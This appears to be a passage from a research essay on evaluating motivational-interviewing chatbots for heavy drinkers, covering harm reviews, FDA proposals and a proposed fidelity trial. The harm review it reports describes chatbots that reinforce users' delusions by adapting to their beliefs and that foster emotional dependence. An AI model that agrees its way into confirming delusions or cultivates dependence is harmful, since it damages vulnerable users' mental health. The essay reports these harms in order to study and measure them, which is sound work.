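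Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, collected 119 articles on such problems. Several of the harms would escape both kinds of score:

- Emotional dependence, in which users crave the chatbot, withdraw from others or relapse after trying to stop. A dependent user may well give high ratings.
- Loss of the chatbot. When a companion app called Soulmate shut down, many of the 58 users whom researchers interviewed described something like bereavement.
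- Exposure of private information. A well-run MI session draws out exactly the kind of details about drinking and family that a user would not want an advertiser to have.
- Gradual reinforcement of delusions, as the chatbot adapts to what the user believes and the user takes its agreement as confirmation.

There is much less evidence that chatbots cause these harms than the list suggests. Of the 29 articles on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to written cases. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives a bad answer, but not that anyone acts on it. Only three of all 119 articles studied patients' own conversations with a chatbot, and six of the seven articles on delusions were conceptual.

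There are more data on dependence, but the direction of cause is unclear. A study that followed 3,843 adolescents found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. In a randomised trial with 981 participants, the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse psychosocial outcomes. Both findings would make sense if people who are struggling turn to chatbots.

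Diel and colleagues looked only for harms and did not assess the quality of the studies, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. But it does give trial designers a list of things to ask about, such as sleep, time spent with other people and distress when the chatbot is unavailable. These take a few minutes to measure, and researchers should ask about them in the control group too.

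### Three meanings of "before"

Whether fidelity should be measured before efficacy depends on what "before" means. It could mean that fidelity is measured first, that a chatbot must pass a fidelity test before anyone may run an efficacy trial, or that interpreting the trial's result requires knowing the chatbot's fidelity.

The case that researchers need fidelity data to interpret a trial's results is very strong. Without these data, a trial can show that a chatbot helps but not that motivational interviewing (MI) does, and a null result can't count against MI. None of the objections changes this. Researchers can score the transcripts at any point, as long as they set the fidelity threshold in advance.

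Measuring fidelity before outcomes is usually sensible because it is cheap and exposes nobody to a bad chatbot. This argument is practical, so it depends on the circumstances. If a trial is quick, small and closely supervised, measuring both together has little downside.

A compulsory pass mark is the hardest requirement to defend. The existing MITI thresholds rest on expert opinion, no one knows which scores matter for chatbots, and a strict threshold could exclude a chatbot that helps people in a new way. The arguments support only a low bar for claiming that a chatbot delivers motivational interviewing (MI), so a developer whose chatbot mostly lectures should not run or advertise a trial of MI. But a chatbot that ignores suicidal messages should not reach unsupervised patients whatever its MI score, and detecting that failure should not require an efficacy trial.

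### What regulators and frameworks ask for

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software intended to treat mental illness. Most mental health apps are sold as wellness products, and the agency has not reviewed them. By November 2025 it had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025). In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

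The agency already expects controlled trials for digital treatments without generative AI. Many people in mental health trials improve on a placebo, so researchers typically compare the treatment with a sham or active control that matches it in everything except the therapeutic element. This includes matching how much people use each program and how easy they find it.

Meeting that standard requires measuring both fidelity and acceptability, to check the sham rather than to predict who improves. A sham for an MI chatbot should get user ratings similar to the real chatbot's but a much lower MI score. If users dislike the sham, they may guess that they are in the control group. If the sham delivers MI, as the spirit-only counselling did in the trial by DiBlasi and colleagues, both groups receive MI.

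In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. The committee wanted comparisons with more than a waiting list, and measures of daily functioning, symptoms and how often the chatbot missed signs of danger. Members thought that generative AI might need new ways to measure "therapeutic consistency", a concept close to fidelity. They favoured starting under clinicians' supervision and proceeding in steps, but the meeting summary does not record a minimum fidelity score for entering a trial.

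On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in all medical devices. Its proposed approach is closer to testing competence first. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports that the approach is inspired by how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed, and that the agency would assess the finished product, not the underlying model alone. A good MITI score for a bare language model would therefore be weak evidence about an app that gives the model a different prompt.

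The proposed evaluation has two parts. In benchmarking, developers would test the product's knowledge, analysis, safety and communication without patients. In clinical confirmation, they would check that it performs as intended in realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options, including running the product on past patients' data, having it converse with people trained to play patients, and conducting prospective studies. *Applied Clinical Trials* reports that not every device would need a prospective study.

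Skipping an efficacy trial would be a mistake for a therapy chatbot. Tests with actors playing patients can show that a chatbot delivers motivational interviewing, but not that it helps patients drink less. Competence predicts outcomes far too weakly to replace a trial, so measuring fidelity first carries the risk that regulators will accept evidence of fidelity in place of evidence of efficacy. This may not happen, since the agency would match the evidence it requires to the risk, and its advisers asked for trials of the depression chatbot.

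The proposal is more convincing about what happens after approval. Developers might have to repeat the benchmarks against thresholds set in advance, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. This is essentially fidelity monitoring, and it directly addresses the problem of updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the agency is concerned about systems that become more directive as a conversation goes on. In an MI chatbot, this would be a loss of fidelity, and raters who read only the first few replies would miss it.

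Lenz points out that the paper does not explain how developers should derive the criteria their products have to meet. MI researchers have the same difficulty with thresholds for chatbots.

None of this is binding yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is explicitly neither guidance nor draft guidance. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that patients, providers and companies sent hundreds of comments.

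Researchers have proposed their own frameworks. HAICEF, which Diel and colleagues use to sort the evidence on harm, has three tiers: basic tests such as replies to written cases, pilot studies with patients, and trials of clinical efficacy. READI is for judging whether an AI system is ready for use in mental health care, and covers safety, privacy, equity, engagement, effectiveness and implementation.

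| | Fidelity | Acceptability | Safety | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's advisers, 2025 | New measures of "therapeutic consistency" | Patient-reported measures; watch for overuse | Missed danger signs; reports of harm | Controlled trials against more than a waiting list |
| FDA's discussion paper, 2026 | Closest match is benchmarking, repeated after approval | Communication quality | Benchmarked; scrutiny rises with risk | Clinical confirmation, not always a prospective study |
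| HAICEF | Would fit in the first tier | Would fit in the second tier | Starts in the first tier | Third tier |
| READI | No heading of its own | Engagement | Its own heading | Effectiveness |

All four include safety and some evidence of benefit. Fidelity to a named therapy is the least clearly defined, and a developer could meet most of these criteria without showing that an "MI chatbot" delivers motivational interviewing (MI).

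### An experiment with two versions of one chatbot

Nobody appears to have tested whether raising a chatbot's fidelity makes its users better off. The experiment would be fairly simple. Zhu and colleagues have already used different prompts to create high- and low-fidelity counsellors from one model, and tested them on simulated smokers. The next step is to test such counsellors with real drinkers, and follow the drinkers long enough to see whether they drink less.

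Researchers would recruit people who drink heavily but are not physically dependent on alcohol, since stopping suddenly can be dangerous for those who are. They would randomly assign them to three groups:

- The high-fidelity group talks to a chatbot whose prompt tells it to reflect, ask permission before advising and draw out the user's own reasons to change.
- The low-fidelity group talks to the same model with a prompt that makes it friendly and informative. It offers facts and tips without asking and does not try to draw out change talk.
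- The diary group records its drinking and has no chatbot.

The low-fidelity version should not confront or shame people, because that would be unethical and would make it too easy for the high-fidelity version to do better. Both versions should have the same name, reply length, reminders and crisis procedures. The design includes the diary group because the dismantling trials of MI found no benefit over minimal help, so there was no effect to attribute to the techniques.

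Before recruiting, raters would score about 50 practice conversations with each version to make sure that the two really differ. During the trial, the researchers would measure four things:

1. Fidelity, from a random sample of conversations scored by people who don't know how the users fared.
2. Ratings, after the first conversation and again at four weeks, including from people who have stopped using the chatbot.
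3. The balance of change talk and sustain talk, coded mainly from the users' messages so that raters can't easily tell which chatbot they were answering.
4. Drinking at three and six months, asked about by someone other than the chatbot, with a blood test for recent alcohol use in at least some participants.

If the effect works through client speech and is as large as the 0.19 standard deviations estimated earlier for removing evocation, the trial would need about 435 people in each group at follow-up. With 30% dropout, it would have to recruit about 620 per group, or 1,860 in total, which is large for a psychotherapy trial but not for a trial of an app.

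The comparison between the two chatbots could come out in several ways.

| High-fidelity version compared with low-fidelity version | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More change talk, less drinking | The MI prompt helps, possibly by way of client speech |
| More change talk, same drinking | Change talk is more a sign of change than a cause |
| Same client speech, less drinking | The MI prompt helps by some other route |
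| Lower ratings, less drinking | Choosing the better-liked version would be a mistake |
| No difference in client speech or drinking | Fidelity matters little over this range, if the estimates are precise |

Even the first result would not prove that change talk caused the improvement, because the researchers would have randomised the prompt, not the change talk. For example, a user who felt respected might both speak more hopefully and drink less.

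A null result would be more informative here than in most MI trials, because the researchers would know that the two treatments differed. With 435 people per group and a standard deviation of 12 drinks, the confidence interval around an estimate of zero would extend about 1.6 drinks a week in either direction. A developer could then reasonably stop paying to raise an already decent MI score and spend the money on keeping users or on safety. Raters would still have to check that a chatbot sold as MI was delivering it.
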